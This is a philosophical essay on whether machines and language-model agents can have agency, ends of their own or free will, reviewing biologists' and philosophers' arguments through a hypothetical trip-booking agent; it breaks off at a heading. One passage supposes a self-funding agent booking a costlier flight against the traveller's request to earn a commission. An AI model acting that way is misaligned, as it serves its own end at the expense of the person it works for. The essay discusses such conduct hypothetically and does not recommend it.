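A programmer can give a machine goals, rewards and lasting plans, but all of these start with the programmer. Several biologists think this rules out agency in every existing machine. In their view, only something that has to keep itself in existence can have ends of its own, so a bacterium is an agent and a program that plans and books a whole trip isn't. Their argument goes like this:

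1. An agent must have ends of its own.
2. Only a system that has to act to keep itself in existence has ends of its own.
3. No present machine has to do this.
4. So no present machine is an agent, and any agency it seems to have belongs to the people who made it or use it.

This is mainly an argument about self-determination. Someone could accept it and still say that a machine wants things. Some of the biologists also deny that machines want things, because they think wanting requires needs.

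The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Suppose the trip agent misreads a time zone and books a flight that the traveller can't catch. Neither she nor the programmer intended that purchase. If the agent had no ends either, perhaps nobody chose that flight, just as nobody steers a lorry that rolls downhill with its brake off. To show that the agency is borrowed, we would also have to show that purposeful-looking behaviour always gets its purpose from somebody.

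### The forum of 2019

In 2019 the *RUSI Journal*, a British journal of defence and security, published three short papers on agency in machines, and the biology journal *Organisms* reprinted them in December 2025. Hossaini wrote the opening paper, and two pairs of biologists replied.

Hossaini uses "agency" for the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. He points out that intelligence doesn't motivate anything by itself, though people who fear superintelligent machines often assume that a clever enough machine would escape its owners' control. He thinks agency comes from what a system does with energy, and he illustrates this by comparing viruses with bacteria. Both carry genetic information, but a virus outside a cell does nothing, while a bacterium captures energy and uses it to maintain itself.

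He warns that if bacteria have agency without intelligence, a machine might acquire it without intelligence too. He mentions a crude robot from 1998 whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Such a robot, he thinks, could spread like an invasive species if it could also produce its own replacements. He therefore wants engineering standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to look for agents that nobody meant to create.

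Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) come closest to making the whole argument in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*. They hold that only cells can have minimal agency. Viruses don't qualify because they need a host cell to do anything, and ecosystems don't either, although they contain agents. An agent has to anticipate outcomes, choose among options and be able to fail. They ask who would judge whether an AI had succeeded, the AI or its creator. If the trip agent books a flight to the wrong airport, for example, only the traveller has a problem.

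A bacterium doesn't judge its own success in any ordinary sense either, but if it fails to find food, it dies, whatever anyone thinks. Soto and Sonnenschein make a similar point by citing the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who remarked around 1800 that living things can be ill and planets can't.

The biologists also argue that life depends on the particular materials organisms are made of, and therefore agency is inseparable from those materials. But even if life depends on them, agency might not. Until people built aircraft, everything that flew under its own power used living wings, but flight didn't require them. Another of their claims is that organisms have a history, because each one comes from earlier organisms, whereas a flame can start without an earlier flame. But the first cells can't have come from earlier cells. If they were agents anyway, an agent doesn't need ancestors. If they weren't,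 it is hard to see how dividing in two could have made their descendants agents.

The physiologist Denis Noble and his brother Raymond put more weight on novelty. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025), they compare choosing to the immune system's response to an unfamiliar germ. The body can't determine in advance which antibody will fit, so it greatly increases the mutation rate in a small stretch of the DNA that codes for antibodies. This produces many variants, and the body uses one that fits well enough. The Nobles speculate that chance events in an organism's nervous system similarly produce options, which the organism compares with the problem it faces. On this account, a choice can be both reasonable and impossible to predict.

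By this standard, an AI that only obeys people is a tool. Adding a random number generator wouldn't change that, because people would have put it there. The Nobles don't rule out artificial agents, but they think such agents would have to use chance at many levels at once, as organisms do.

Some programs already come close to what the immune system does. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a program can use it to generate a thousand solutions and keep the ones that pass a test. The Nobles could object that engineers designed this procedure, but the immune system didn't design its own procedure either, since natural selection produced it. Their requirement then becomes a question of where a system's abilities and ends come from. They also say that an entirely predictable AI couldn't be an agent, which seems too strong. Someone who returns a lost wallet still acts, even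 if we could be certain beforehand that she would return it.

### The same bacteria on both sides

Maturana used simple organisms to argue that everything alive has cognition. By contrast, the biologist Johannes Jaeger holds in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that bacteria are natural agents and that natural agency "does not require any cognition or intention". Hossaini likewise thinks that agency evolved long before intelligence.

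They hardly disagree about what bacteria do. Jaeger thinks a bacterium has a predictive model of the world, in the broad sense that it contains mechanisms that work because of the likely effects of its actions. Maturana called living things "inferential systems" for much the same reason. The bacterium has a little cognition, like the slime mould, if cognition includes any use of information, but none if cognition means something like human thought, in which case agency doesn't need cognition.

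A similar disagreement about words arises over machines. Hossaini and Jaeger could agree about every move a chess program makes and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Hossaini can call it intelligent and deny that it is an agent. Jaeger thinks real intelligence depends on agency, so for him the program only calculates.

One disagreement that doesn't depend on vocabulary is whether a machine that gets better at reasoning will start to pursue ends that nobody gave it. Hossaini sees no reason why it would. The case of KD, the apathetic stroke patient, supports this view for people. But engineers often train machines to reason by rewarding them for reaching goals, so a machine might start to pursue such ends as it learns to reason.

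### Does "agency" explain anything in biology?

The argument depends on organisms having a property called agency. In *How Life Works* (2023), the science writer Philip Ball argued that they do, and that biologists have been too reluctant to talk about goals and purposes. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne disagreed in a 2025 paper, *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, which criticised biologists and philosophers who think that neither the mechanisms in organisms nor natural selection can explain agency. DiFrisco and Gawne found no evidence that the concept had helped anyone do better experiments, and thought that feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection explained the same behaviour better.

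If a bacterium is swimming towards sugar and someone moves the sugar, the bacterium changes course. Biologists can explain this through how its receptors respond to sugar, how chemical changes to those receptors act as a short memory, and how both affect its flagella. It isn't clear what calling the bacterium an agent would add to that explanation.

People on Ball's side can answer that goals help us predict behaviour when we don't know the mechanism. If we know that an animal is trying to get home, we can predict that it will go round a fallen tree, even if we know nothing about its brain. This is a good reason to talk about goals, but it applies equally to machines, since we can predict that the trip agent will try another airline when the first is full. So the usefulness of talking about goals can't show that organisms have a kind of agency that machines lack.

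DiFrisco and Gawne's view doesn't clearly help the case for machine agency either. If agency in organisms is only evolved feedback, a machine with feedback differs from an organism mainly in that engineers built it. But a distinction can be real without explaining much. Whether a painting is a forgery doesn't explain its colours, but it is still a fact about the painting. Similarly, a bacterium might have ends of its own even if biologists never need to mention them in an experiment.

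### Jaeger on mimicry

Jaeger argues that algorithms can only imitate agency. An organism's main goal is to go on living, and nobody gave it that goal. A program works on behalf of the people who supplied its instructions, data and objectives, even when training makes their influence very indirect. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm can't want or need anything, because it isn't alive.

A robot body wouldn't change his mind, because software moves a robot's arm through motors and interfaces that engineers provide. In a cell, by contrast, the genes code for enzymes that copy and read the genes. Those enzymes fold into working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains, so no line separates the cell's software from its hardware.

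This difference is real, but Jaeger needs to connect it to ends. A woman with a prosthetic arm can reach for a cup, even though engineers made the arm. Jaeger could say that she acts because the end comes from the rest of her, which did make itself. In that case, agency requires ends, and it requires self-made hardware only if nothing else can produce them.

Jaeger also notes that programs can simulate self-production, as researchers have known for decades. He doubts that such a simulation would be alive, because it would leave out how organisms are embedded in the physical world. But an imitation of acting may be closer to the real thing than an imitation of living is, because it can have real effects. For example, a program that imitates a travel clerk can buy a real ticket.

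Jaeger's predictions about what machines can do have held up poorly. He argued that an algorithm operates in a "small world", where every problem is precisely defined, while organisms live in a "large world" and have to work out which problems matter. He concluded that algorithms couldn't deal with ambiguity, and wrote that a purely formal system has no double meanings. Language models now explain puns and work out what people mean by vague requests. They may have learned to do this from text by people who already knew what was relevant, but they can do it.

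These predictions aren't essential to the argument about agency. Jaeger made them look essential by including the ability to set one's own goals in his definition of general intelligence. By that definition, a machine could do every task better than any human and still not be generally intelligent. The biologists' case is stronger without claims about which tasks machines can do.

### Barandiaran's verdict on language models

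Barandiaran, one of the philosophers who proposed the three conditions for agency in 2009, applied them to language models with Lola Almendros in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They found that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the interactional asymmetry condition.

A language model isn't an individual in their sense because its own activity doesn't produce or maintain it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the billions of numbers that transform the text, or the computer, which works the same way whatever it is running. The trip agent has the same problem. A company might run a thousand copies of it at once on the same hardware, and nothing the copies do determines whether they are one agent or a thousand.

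Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the model lacks normativity because it doesn't risk falling apart and its goals come from training. They describe its output as "purpose-structured", since it learned from texts that people wrote for purposes, and "purpose-bounded", since further training keeps it within limits that people set. But they don't think it cares about reaching a goal. As evidence, they point out that a model can often identify its mistakes when someone asks but doesn't notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, because developers train reasoning models to check their own work, and those models often correct themselves without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that this habit also came from training, but then they can no longer use the model's behavior as evidence that the norm is missing.

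They are less strict about asymmetry. A model on its own only responds to prompts, but in an agent's loop it reads its own earlier output, which influences what it does next. They compare this to the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who regains some control over his life by leaving himself notes.

They conclude that a language model is something like a library that talks. According to Facal, Barandiaran suggested at the 2026 symposium that current AI is intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described it as agency without intelligence. Floridi counts a system as an agent if it can do things without outside control, so part of this disagreement is about what "agency" means.

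Unlike Jaeger, Barandiaran and Almendros hold, as the 2009 definition did, that norms can come from habits as well as from metabolism. This difference matters a great deal for machines. A person's habits support one another and form an identity, which creates further norms. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, though a bad sentence wouldn't harm her health. This view fits human life better than an account based only on survival, since people go on hunger strike and die for causes. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by the benefit to relatives or others of the same species, but treats suicide as an exception.

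If habits can create norms, however, the second premise no longer requires a living body. A machine could have ends of its own if its habits maintained each other and it acted to keep them going. Barandiaran and Almendros don't think language models have anything like this, but their claim is about how present models work and doesn't rule out other machines that do.

### Human ends come from outside too

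A common argument against machines having ends of their own is that people assign those ends. According to Facal, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University told the symposium that AI agents can interact and adapt but don't direct themselves, because their goals remain "externally assigned". Marion Korosec-Serfaty of the Université du Québec à Montréal appealed to Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an internal source of purpose, and artefacts, which get theirs from somebody else.

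Sebo's warning against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans applies here. Nobody chooses to like sugar or to fear heights, and most people get their language, manners and many ambitions from others. If an end must start with the agent to be the agent's own, humans have few or no ends of their own.

The biologists can reply that evolution has no purposes, so when it gives an animal a taste for sugar, that end can belong only to the animal, whereas an engineer who programs a goal into a machine had that goal first. But animals can also get ends from people who had a purpose. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd, and a sheepdog on a farm serves the farmer's ends. Yet the dog is plainly the one herding, and it may try to round up children when there are no sheep.

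Engineered bacteria are an even closer comparison. Since the late 1970s, scientists have modified *E. coli* to make human insulin. A modified bacterium still feeds and repairs itself, so it meets the three conditions. But making insulin uses energy and doesn't benefit the bacterium, so that end seems to be the company's. One system can therefore have both its own ends and someone else's, and we can tell them apart without asking who designed it.

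The sheepdog suggests testing instead whether an end survives when the person who gave it no longer wants it. The trip agent's goal of reaching New York fails this test, because the agent drops it without resistance if the traveller changes the instruction to Boston. Habits from training do better, because a model trained to be polite stays polite with users who would prefer it to be rude. But persistence can't be enough, since a clock also keeps time after its maker has died. The biologists would say that the clock has nothing to lose. Their argument therefore has to rely on self-maintenance, and gets little support from the fact that somebody assigned the goal.

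### Agents that aren't alive

Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024) builds on the fact that the three conditions for agency proposed in 2009 don't mention being alive. It argues that a person and a computer solving a problem together can form an agent that isn't an organism, if each continually affects what the other does next. The same can be true of a group. But both systems meet the conditions because of the living people in them.

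This explains the trip agent well when it works closely with the traveller. They buy the ticket together, and she supplies the goal. It also supports the biologists' conclusion that the machine's agency is borrowed, because without her the remaining system no longer meets the conditions.

The argument also has a weakness, because its result depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. In the example from 2009, a kitten that its mother keeps warm isn't an agent, because the mother provides the warmth. Tomczyk reports Fred Cummins's reply that if we treat the cat family as one system, the warmth comes from inside it. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw such boundaries differently for different purposes. But an agent was supposed to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. If observers can choose the boundary, they can also draw it around the trip agent and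 its servers.

Companies are a harder case for the biologists. A company replaces its staff, as a cell replaces its molecules, and it has to earn money or close. It can also pursue an aim that few of its employees care about. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* says that both companies and AI systems can be goal-directed agents without being human. But a company still needs people to do its thinking, so while it shows that an agent needn't be an organism, it doesn't show that an agent could have no living parts.

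### Chess pieces with drives of their own

In *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kofman, Campitelli and Levin tested whether simple parts can produce something that looks like a shared goal. They replaced the chess player with a team of pieces, each with its own drives. A piece could see only a few squares around it, remembered no earlier moves and couldn't plan ahead. It tried to capture enemy pieces, which counted as food, and its "hunger" rose with every turn since its last capture. Pieces could tell each other where they saw important enemies. On each turn, the program moved whichever piece had the most pressing reason to move.

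The team played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, which the researchers weakened by making it choose its second- or third-best move. The researchers first set the pieces' rules by hand, then let the rules evolve over 500 generations, favouring teams that won more games.

| Team | Games won |
|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 0% |
| Rules set by hand | 20% |
| Rules set by hand, plus a drive to threaten enemy pieces and a view of seven squares | 42% |
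| Evolved rules | 44% |

The evolved teams reached ratings of up to 1,050, about the level of a casual player. Kofman and colleagues argue that the pieces' separate motives add up to a goal that belongs to the team, checkmating the enemy king, and that nobody programmed this goal.

That claim is too strong for the evolved teams. The researchers selected them for winning, and a team can win at chess only by checkmate. One of the rules that could evolve also made pieces approach the enemy king. The teams with hand-set rules are a better test, because the researchers did not select them for winning. But Campitelli, a former chess coach, played against the pieces and found that they behaved as if they had no concept of checkmate. They were good at capturing pieces, and then either trapped the king in a draw or mated it by luck. A spectator might mistake the pieces' many small plans to capture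 for a plan to win.

The results for hunger are interesting because the biologists put so much weight on need. When the hungriest pieces moved first, the team won 10% of its games, compared with 16% when the pieces that had waited longest moved first. In the best evolved teams, hunger had almost no influence. This doesn't show that needs are unimportant for agency, because the pieces had no real needs. Hunger was only a number, and a piece came to no harm if its number kept rising.

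So the experiment doesn't refute the argument from self-maintenance. If anything, it supports the biologists' warning that we can see goals in a system's behaviour when it has none. It also shows that lacking a central planner doesn't count against a system, and as far as anyone knows, brains don't have one either.

### A robot that has to feed itself

Hossaini worries about machines that find their own energy. Such machines are also the best test of whether self-maintenance creates purposes. Engineers in Bristol went some way towards building one in the 2000s. Their robot, EcoBot-II, ran on electricity from microbes that digested dead flies. But people supplied the flies, and the robot relied on living organisms to digest them.

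Suppose instead that a robot runs on sunlight. It uses 1% of its charge each minute, and the nearest sunny spot is 15 minutes away, so it has to set off before its charge drops below 15%. If an engineer programs it to leave at 20%, that rule is the engineer's. But the engineer could also build a hundred robots with random rules, let them run, and copy the rules of those that made it back to the sun. After a few rounds, most robots would leave in time, although nobody had calculated the 15% threshold. Their rules would have come about much as a bacterium's did.

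Like the vacuum cleaner, though, this robot would survive a flat battery. The engineer can also change that, by storing the robot's program only in memory that is erased when the power runs out. The charge then preserves the program, the program steers the robot to the light, and the light restores the charge. Each process depends on another, and they all stop if the robot stays in the dark. This seems to meet the conditions of 2009, or to come very close.

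But the engineer could then turn an agent into a mere machine by replacing one memory chip, without changing anything the robot does until its battery runs out. It is hard to believe that replacing a chip could make this difference, so either a system can have ends without risking its existence, or it must risk more than this robot does.

Jaeger and Soto and Sonnenschein would say that it needs much more, because an agent has to make its own parts:

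| | Gets its own energy | Stops existing if it fails | Makes its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes, from a charger | No | No |
| Solar robot with erasable program | Yes | Its program does | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By that standard, no robot that engineers know how to build is an agent. The standard explains why a bacterium has more at stake, since everything in it depends on its continuing to work. But making one's own parts is a matter of degree. People can't make nine of the amino acids in their proteins and have to get them from food. It also isn't obvious why being able to repair its wheels would make a robot want to reach the window if it hadn't wanted to before.

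Software could depend on money as living things depend on energy. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) discusses a proposal by Suzuki for programs that have to pay fees to stay on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A secret cryptographic key gives each program an identity, and sending transactions lets it affect its surroundings. Suzuki leaves open whether the need to pay could become the program's own norm or would remain one its designers imposed. The identity is also weak, because it comes from a key that someone could copy and not from the program keeping itself together by its own activity.

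A trip agent could work under similar conditions if it had to pay for its own servers out of airline commissions and its operator deleted it when the money ran out. If it learned to look for work and save for quiet months, it would have an end that explains why it takes on trips, as a human assistant's wages explain why she does. That end might conflict with the traveller's. She asked for the cheapest flight that would get her to New York by Thursday, but the agent might book a more expensive one because it needs the commission.

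## Choice, free will and language models: the philosophers' dispute, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several philosophers have asked whether machines can choose, and their answers depend largely on how much volition they think an agent needs. Some require none, while others think an agent has to choose what kind of being to become. Wong (2025) complains that many writers on AI, including Luciano Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act and don't ask how that is possible.

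### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued that language models had separated successful action from intelligence. His evidence included mistakes that ChatGPT made in early 2023. For example, when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to answer "Laura".

Current models answer such riddles easily, but Floridi's argument doesn't depend on models getting them wrong. In an interview with Public Seminar in 2025, he compared AI to a dishwasher. A visitor can't tell from clean plates whether a person or a machine washed them, though the two wash very differently. He also imagined a machine assembling a million-piece puzzle from the blank side. The machine is only matching shapes, but someone watching from the front sees a famous painting appear and assumes the machine understands it. According to an introduction to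 his work in Syndicate, Floridi thinks AI succeeds partly because people adapt its surroundings to it, much as a dishwasher needs a closed box.

In 2004 Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings affect each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: the system can learn from its interactions and change how it behaves.

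The trip agent seems to meet all three criteria, because it reads web pages and buys tickets, moves from one step to the next by itself, and can make a note to avoid a site that keeps timing out. None of the criteria includes wanting or choosing, and a lecture announcement, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes Floridi as holding that AI acts without any intention. So he doesn't require volition in any of the five senses.

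This undemanding notion of agency is useful when nobody needs to settle whether machines have minds. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), for instance, draws on it to study how AI agents influence one another. But the dishwasher example also raises a problem for Floridi, because if clean plates don't show that a machine understands, a ticket may not show that a machine acted. He judges intelligence by how a system works and agency mostly by what it does, so it isn't surprising that he finds agency without intelligence. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* recommends defining AI in a way that leaves open whether it is an agent.

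In a 2023 reply, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier of the University of Konstanz makes two objections. One is that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text alone. A user writes the prompt, checks the result and asks for corrections, so the agent is the user and the model together, and the user is intelligent. This objection applies better to the chatbots of 2023 than to an agent that works for hours after a single instruction. Also, asking for text and corrections doesn't make the user its writer, just as an editor who commissions an article and asks for corrections hasn't written it.

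Van Lier also thinks Floridi's notion is too broad. Floridi and Sanders started from the idea that an agent is anything that affects its environment, and accepted that this didn't distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause". The objection works against that starting point but not the three criteria, since an earthquake can't learn. Floridi made the same point about a sea wave, which can't learn to make a better difference than the one it makes.

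Van Lier prefers to say that an agent is something that things can be "up to", an idea from the philosopher Helen Steward. A hungry animal has to eat, but when it eats and how it gets to the food are up to it. An agent's behaviour follows patterns that others can roughly predict, but the agent can always depart from them. Van Lier leaves open whether language models qualify. They are hard to predict exactly because they choose words partly at random, which doesn't show that any choice was up to them.

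Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* offers the octopus arm as a counterexample to Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency. The arm seems to meet all three, being interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but few people would call it an agent. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the arm itself controls where it bends. It also seems to store patterns of movement learned from experience.

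Figà-Talamanca explains why by imagining a severed arm making the same movement. It wouldn't be fetching anything, because there would be no mouth to bring the food to. The movement counts as fetching only because of what it does for the whole octopus. Similarly, the software in a self-driving car calculates routes, but this counts as driving only because a passenger wants to go somewhere. On this view, an agent has to generate its own goals as well as pursue them. The arm pursues goals it didn't generate, and the octopus's brain can't pursue its goals without the rest of the body.

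The trip agent differs from a severed arm because someone who found its log, without knowing who had started it, could still work out what it was trying to do. The log would show that it rejects flights that arrive late and tries another airline when a payment fails. Figà-Talamanca accepts that we can understand one sailor's steering without knowing about the whole voyage, and in this respect the trip agent is more like the sailor than the arm. But it did not generate its own goal. The objection therefore requires self-determination, as the biologists' argument does, but does not require that an agent keep itself in existence.

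### Free will as the best explanation

List asks for more than Floridi does, but he still thinks that AI systems could have free will. He means free will in the everyday sense in which a judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. It has three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
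- Causal control: those states make the difference to what it does.

List judges whether a system meets them by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that makes choices. He takes this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

The trip agent's store of fares looks like a belief, and its goal looks like a desire. One objection is that language models sometimes change their answers when people reword a question, so they may have no stable beliefs. List replies that beliefs might be useful for predicting text, just as an accurate map is useful to a traveller. Researchers can then investigate whether a particular model has them.

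Alternative possibilities seem harder for a computer, which may always do the same thing when it starts from exactly the same state. Suppose that the trip agent wants a ticket under $400 and believes that two flights qualify. Many different states of its circuits fit that description:

| Exact state of the circuits | Goal and beliefs | Flight it buys |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Ticket under $400; two flights qualify | 9.40 |
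| State 2 | Ticket under $400; two flights qualify | 10.15 |

Someone who knows the agent's exact state can rule out one of the flights, but someone who knows only its goal and beliefs can't. List thinks free will concerns descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs, so the agent has alternatives even if its circuits are deterministic.

The same is true of a coin, though. The description "someone has just tossed it" leaves both heads and tails possible, but the coin doesn't choose. List can answer that treating the coin as an agent doesn't help to explain how it lands. But this answer relies mostly on intentional agency, and List himself argues that explaining behaviour by goals already assumes that the agent had options.

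Causal control is easier to test. The trip agent's goal controls the purchase if the agent wouldn't have bought the ticket without the goal, and would still have bought it in other similar circumstances. An engineer can change the goal's destination from New York to Boston and see whether the ticket changes. She can then restore the goal and alter something irrelevant, such as the order of the flights on the website. If the agent now buys a different flight, its goal explains why it bought a ticket to New York but not why it chose that flight.

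List does not attribute free will to a thermostat. A mechanical explanation of its behaviour is simpler than saying that it believes the room is too cold and chooses to turn on the heating, and just as good. He says the same about a simple chess program. This seems to imply that the trip agent would lose its free will if someone found a simple enough mechanical explanation of it. List answers that a good explanation is evidence of a capacity and needn't be what the capacity consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. But the chess program scores moves and picks the best, much as the trip agent does with flights, so it is hard to say what capacity the agent has that the program lacks.

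List's conditions may also count some unfree agents as free. He says people who act from compulsion don't have free will. Yet Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, and that desire makes the difference to whether he takes it. The addict seems to meet all three conditions, unless a desire he rejects doesn't count. List allows that the conditions may need refining. As they stand, they describe agency better than freedom, because they require an agent to want and choose but not to set its own ends or approve of what it wants.

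List thinks AI systems can be agents even though many of them do nothing until someone prompts them. He compares these systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies similar conditions to agents built on language models. One of his two cases is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. It proposes its own next task, such as making a pickaxe, writes a program to carry it out and revises the program if it fails. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of existing drones. Martela concludes that both have "functional free will". In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that we need to assume this to understand such agents and predict what they will do.

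Voyager is a more useful case than the drone, because the drone is fictional and nobody can observe what it does. Voyager shows that a program can choose tasks nobody listed for it, but its designers set its overall aim, which was to discover as many different things as possible. Even if we need to treat Voyager as having goals to predict what it will do, that doesn't settle whether it has free will, because a person playing against a chess program also does well to assume that it is trying to win.

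### Does a language model believe or want anything?

Anandi Hattiangadi told the 2026 symposium on agency that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so she would deny that any of them meets List's first condition. If she is right, the standard theory of action implies that they never act, however well they plan. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) comes close to this view. It argues that AI agents aren't known to have mental states, which suggests that they lack genuine agency. However, a system could have beliefs without anyone knowing that it does.

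The answer depends partly on what a belief is. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* contrasts dispositional and representational theories. On dispositional theories, a system believes that a flight costs $310 if it is disposed to act as though that were the price. The trip agent easily passes that test. On representational theories, the system needs an internal state that represents the price, so we would have to look inside the model to check.

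In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave language models the names of places and recorded the models' internal activity. A simple formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. The models had learned from text alone, yet they had something like a map. Hattiangadi thinks language models only reproduce patterns in text, but a model might learn to represent places because doing so helps it reproduce those patterns.

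A map inside a model isn't necessarily a belief, since an atlas also contains coordinates and has no beliefs. Better evidence of a belief would be that changing the map changes what the model does, such as which airport it suggests. The best candidate for a desire is still the trip agent's stored goal, since a map certainly isn't one.

Hattiangadi might say that the words in that goal, "New York by Thursday", mean nothing to the model. But then the model's beliefs would have no content, for the same reason as its desires. It would lack both cognition and a will, so its failure to be an agent wouldn't show that agency needs a will as well as cognition.

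### Creating a reason by committing to it

Some philosophers accept that machines can compare options and think the difficulty comes when neither option is better. Ruth Chang imagines someone choosing between life as a philosopher and as a trapeze artist, who has gone through all her reasons and found that they don't favour either career. This person could pick one at random or go through the reasons again. Chang thinks the person could also create a reason by committing herself to it. For example, she might decide to let her secret love of sequins count in favour of the circus. By doing so, she partly makes herself into a person for whom this matters.

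Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, call this ability a hallmark of agency and argue that AI doesn't have it. Their examples are programs in which several neural networks vote on a question, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If the vote is tied, the program may use one of four methods:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Logic | Say "dog", because dogs were more common in the training photographs |
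| Mathematics | Compare how confident the networks were on average |
| Arbitrary rule | Follow the network with the lowest number |
| Randomness | Generate random numbers and follow the network with the highest |

Logic and mathematics supply more evidence, and an arbitrary rule or a random number only gives an answer, but none of them creates a reason. Swanepoel and Corks contrast these methods with a manager choosing between two equally good job applicants. She decides that one applicant's membership of a debating club will count in his favour, and hires him.

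The comparison with photographs is unfair, because whether a photograph shows a dog is a question of fact, and humans can't make it show one by committing to a reason either. The manager isn't a very good example of agency at its best, since the rejected applicant could reasonably have preferred a coin toss to a criterion the manager made up after reading both applications. Chang's idea works better for choices about one's own life.

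An agent that uses a language model can at least act as if it were making a commitment. Faced with two equally good flights, the trip agent could write in its memory that it will favour morning flights from now on. Swanepoel and Corks would probably say that this isn't a real commitment, because they think a machine has no sense of itself. But people can also pick at random and make up a reason afterwards. One way to tell a real commitment from a made-up reason is to see whether the reason affects later choices. If the new trapeze artist never cares about sequins again, she probably didn't commit to anything. We could test the trip agent's note in the same way.

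Chang's own work contains a better argument against simple machines. She describes the options in some hard choices as "on a par", which is different from being exactly equal. Suppose that the philosophy job turns out to pay $100 a year more. If the two careers had been exactly equal, this should settle the choice, but it probably doesn't. A program that gives each option a single score can't be in that position. If two flights score 80 and one of them adds a free coffee worth 1 point, the program picks that one. But a program could instead rate price and comfort separately, and find that neither flight is better on both counts even with the coffee.

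### Choosing what to become

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gives a more demanding account. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses his work to contrast "mechanistic" agency, the ability to process information and act on it, with "volitional" agency, which depends on what the agent wants to become.

Taylor distinguished two ways of evaluating options. A customer who receives $20 too much in change evaluates weakly if she compares the money with the risk of getting caught. She evaluates strongly if she asks whether keeping it would be dishonest and whether she wants to be a person who does such things. Strong evaluation is a form of reflective will, since she judges her wish to keep the money and not only the consequences of keeping it.

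Dai argues that AI can't do this because it has no desire to be a particular kind of agent. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so its decisions don't make it a particular kind of agent. That argument is weaker for an agent with memory, which can write itself a rule and read it every time it runs afterward.

Dai also considers a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers by a written list of principles. This resembles asking which version of the model would be morally better. But people wrote the principles, so Dai thinks any purpose in the process is theirs.

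This reply relies on another of Taylor's ideas, that agents have original purposes while machines have derivative ones. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that. If they used the same program for something else, it would be doing something else. The trip agent doesn't fit this description so well. An engineer testing the software may not care whether anyone gets to New York, but the agent will still look for a flight there. What it does depends on its stored goal, not on her purpose. Taylor could still call its purpose derivative, because the engineer gave it the goal. Dai is right that making the agent more capable wouldn't change that.

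Dai concedes that nobody can verify whether strong evaluation is taking place in a machine, so it is hard to see how Dai can be sure that it isn't.

### Animals, small children and habits

One way to test these accounts is to see what else they exclude. A requirement is probably too strict for agency in general if it rules out dogs, or an adult who locks her front door every morning without thinking about it.

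| Requirement | Dog | Two-year-old | Adult locking the door from habit | Trip agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List's three conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Real beliefs, desires and intentions | Probably | Yes | Yes | Hattiangadi says no |
| Creating reasons by commitment | Probably not | Probably not | Not at the time | Unclear |
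| Strong evaluation | No | No | Not at the time | Dai says no |
| Original purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dai says no |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) illustrates reflection with a person who asks why she eats when stressed and decides to eat differently. A dog can't reflect on its eating this way, but its eating is still its own action.

Habits are a harder case for strict accounts. The woman at the door doesn't compare options, create a reason or ask what kind of person she wants to be. Yet locking the door is something she does, and if the key sticks she will try again. A follower of Taylor could say that her habit expresses an earlier decision to be careful. That might be true of locking the door, but it isn't true of habits such as nail-biting, which people rarely decide to start. List has less trouble with habits because he allows an agent to evaluate its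 options quickly and by instinct.

So strong evaluation and the creation of reasons are more plausible as accounts of what is special about adult humans. Taylor presented strong evaluation as a feature of human agency, and Swanepoel and Corks call the creation of reasons only one hallmark among several. A machine without these abilities could still be an agent, as a dog is. Original purpose, by contrast, includes all the ordinary cases and excludes the trip agent. But anyone who relies on it has to explain what makes a purpose original, and whether the sheepdog's urge to herd is original even though farmers bred it into the dog.

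### Agency in degrees

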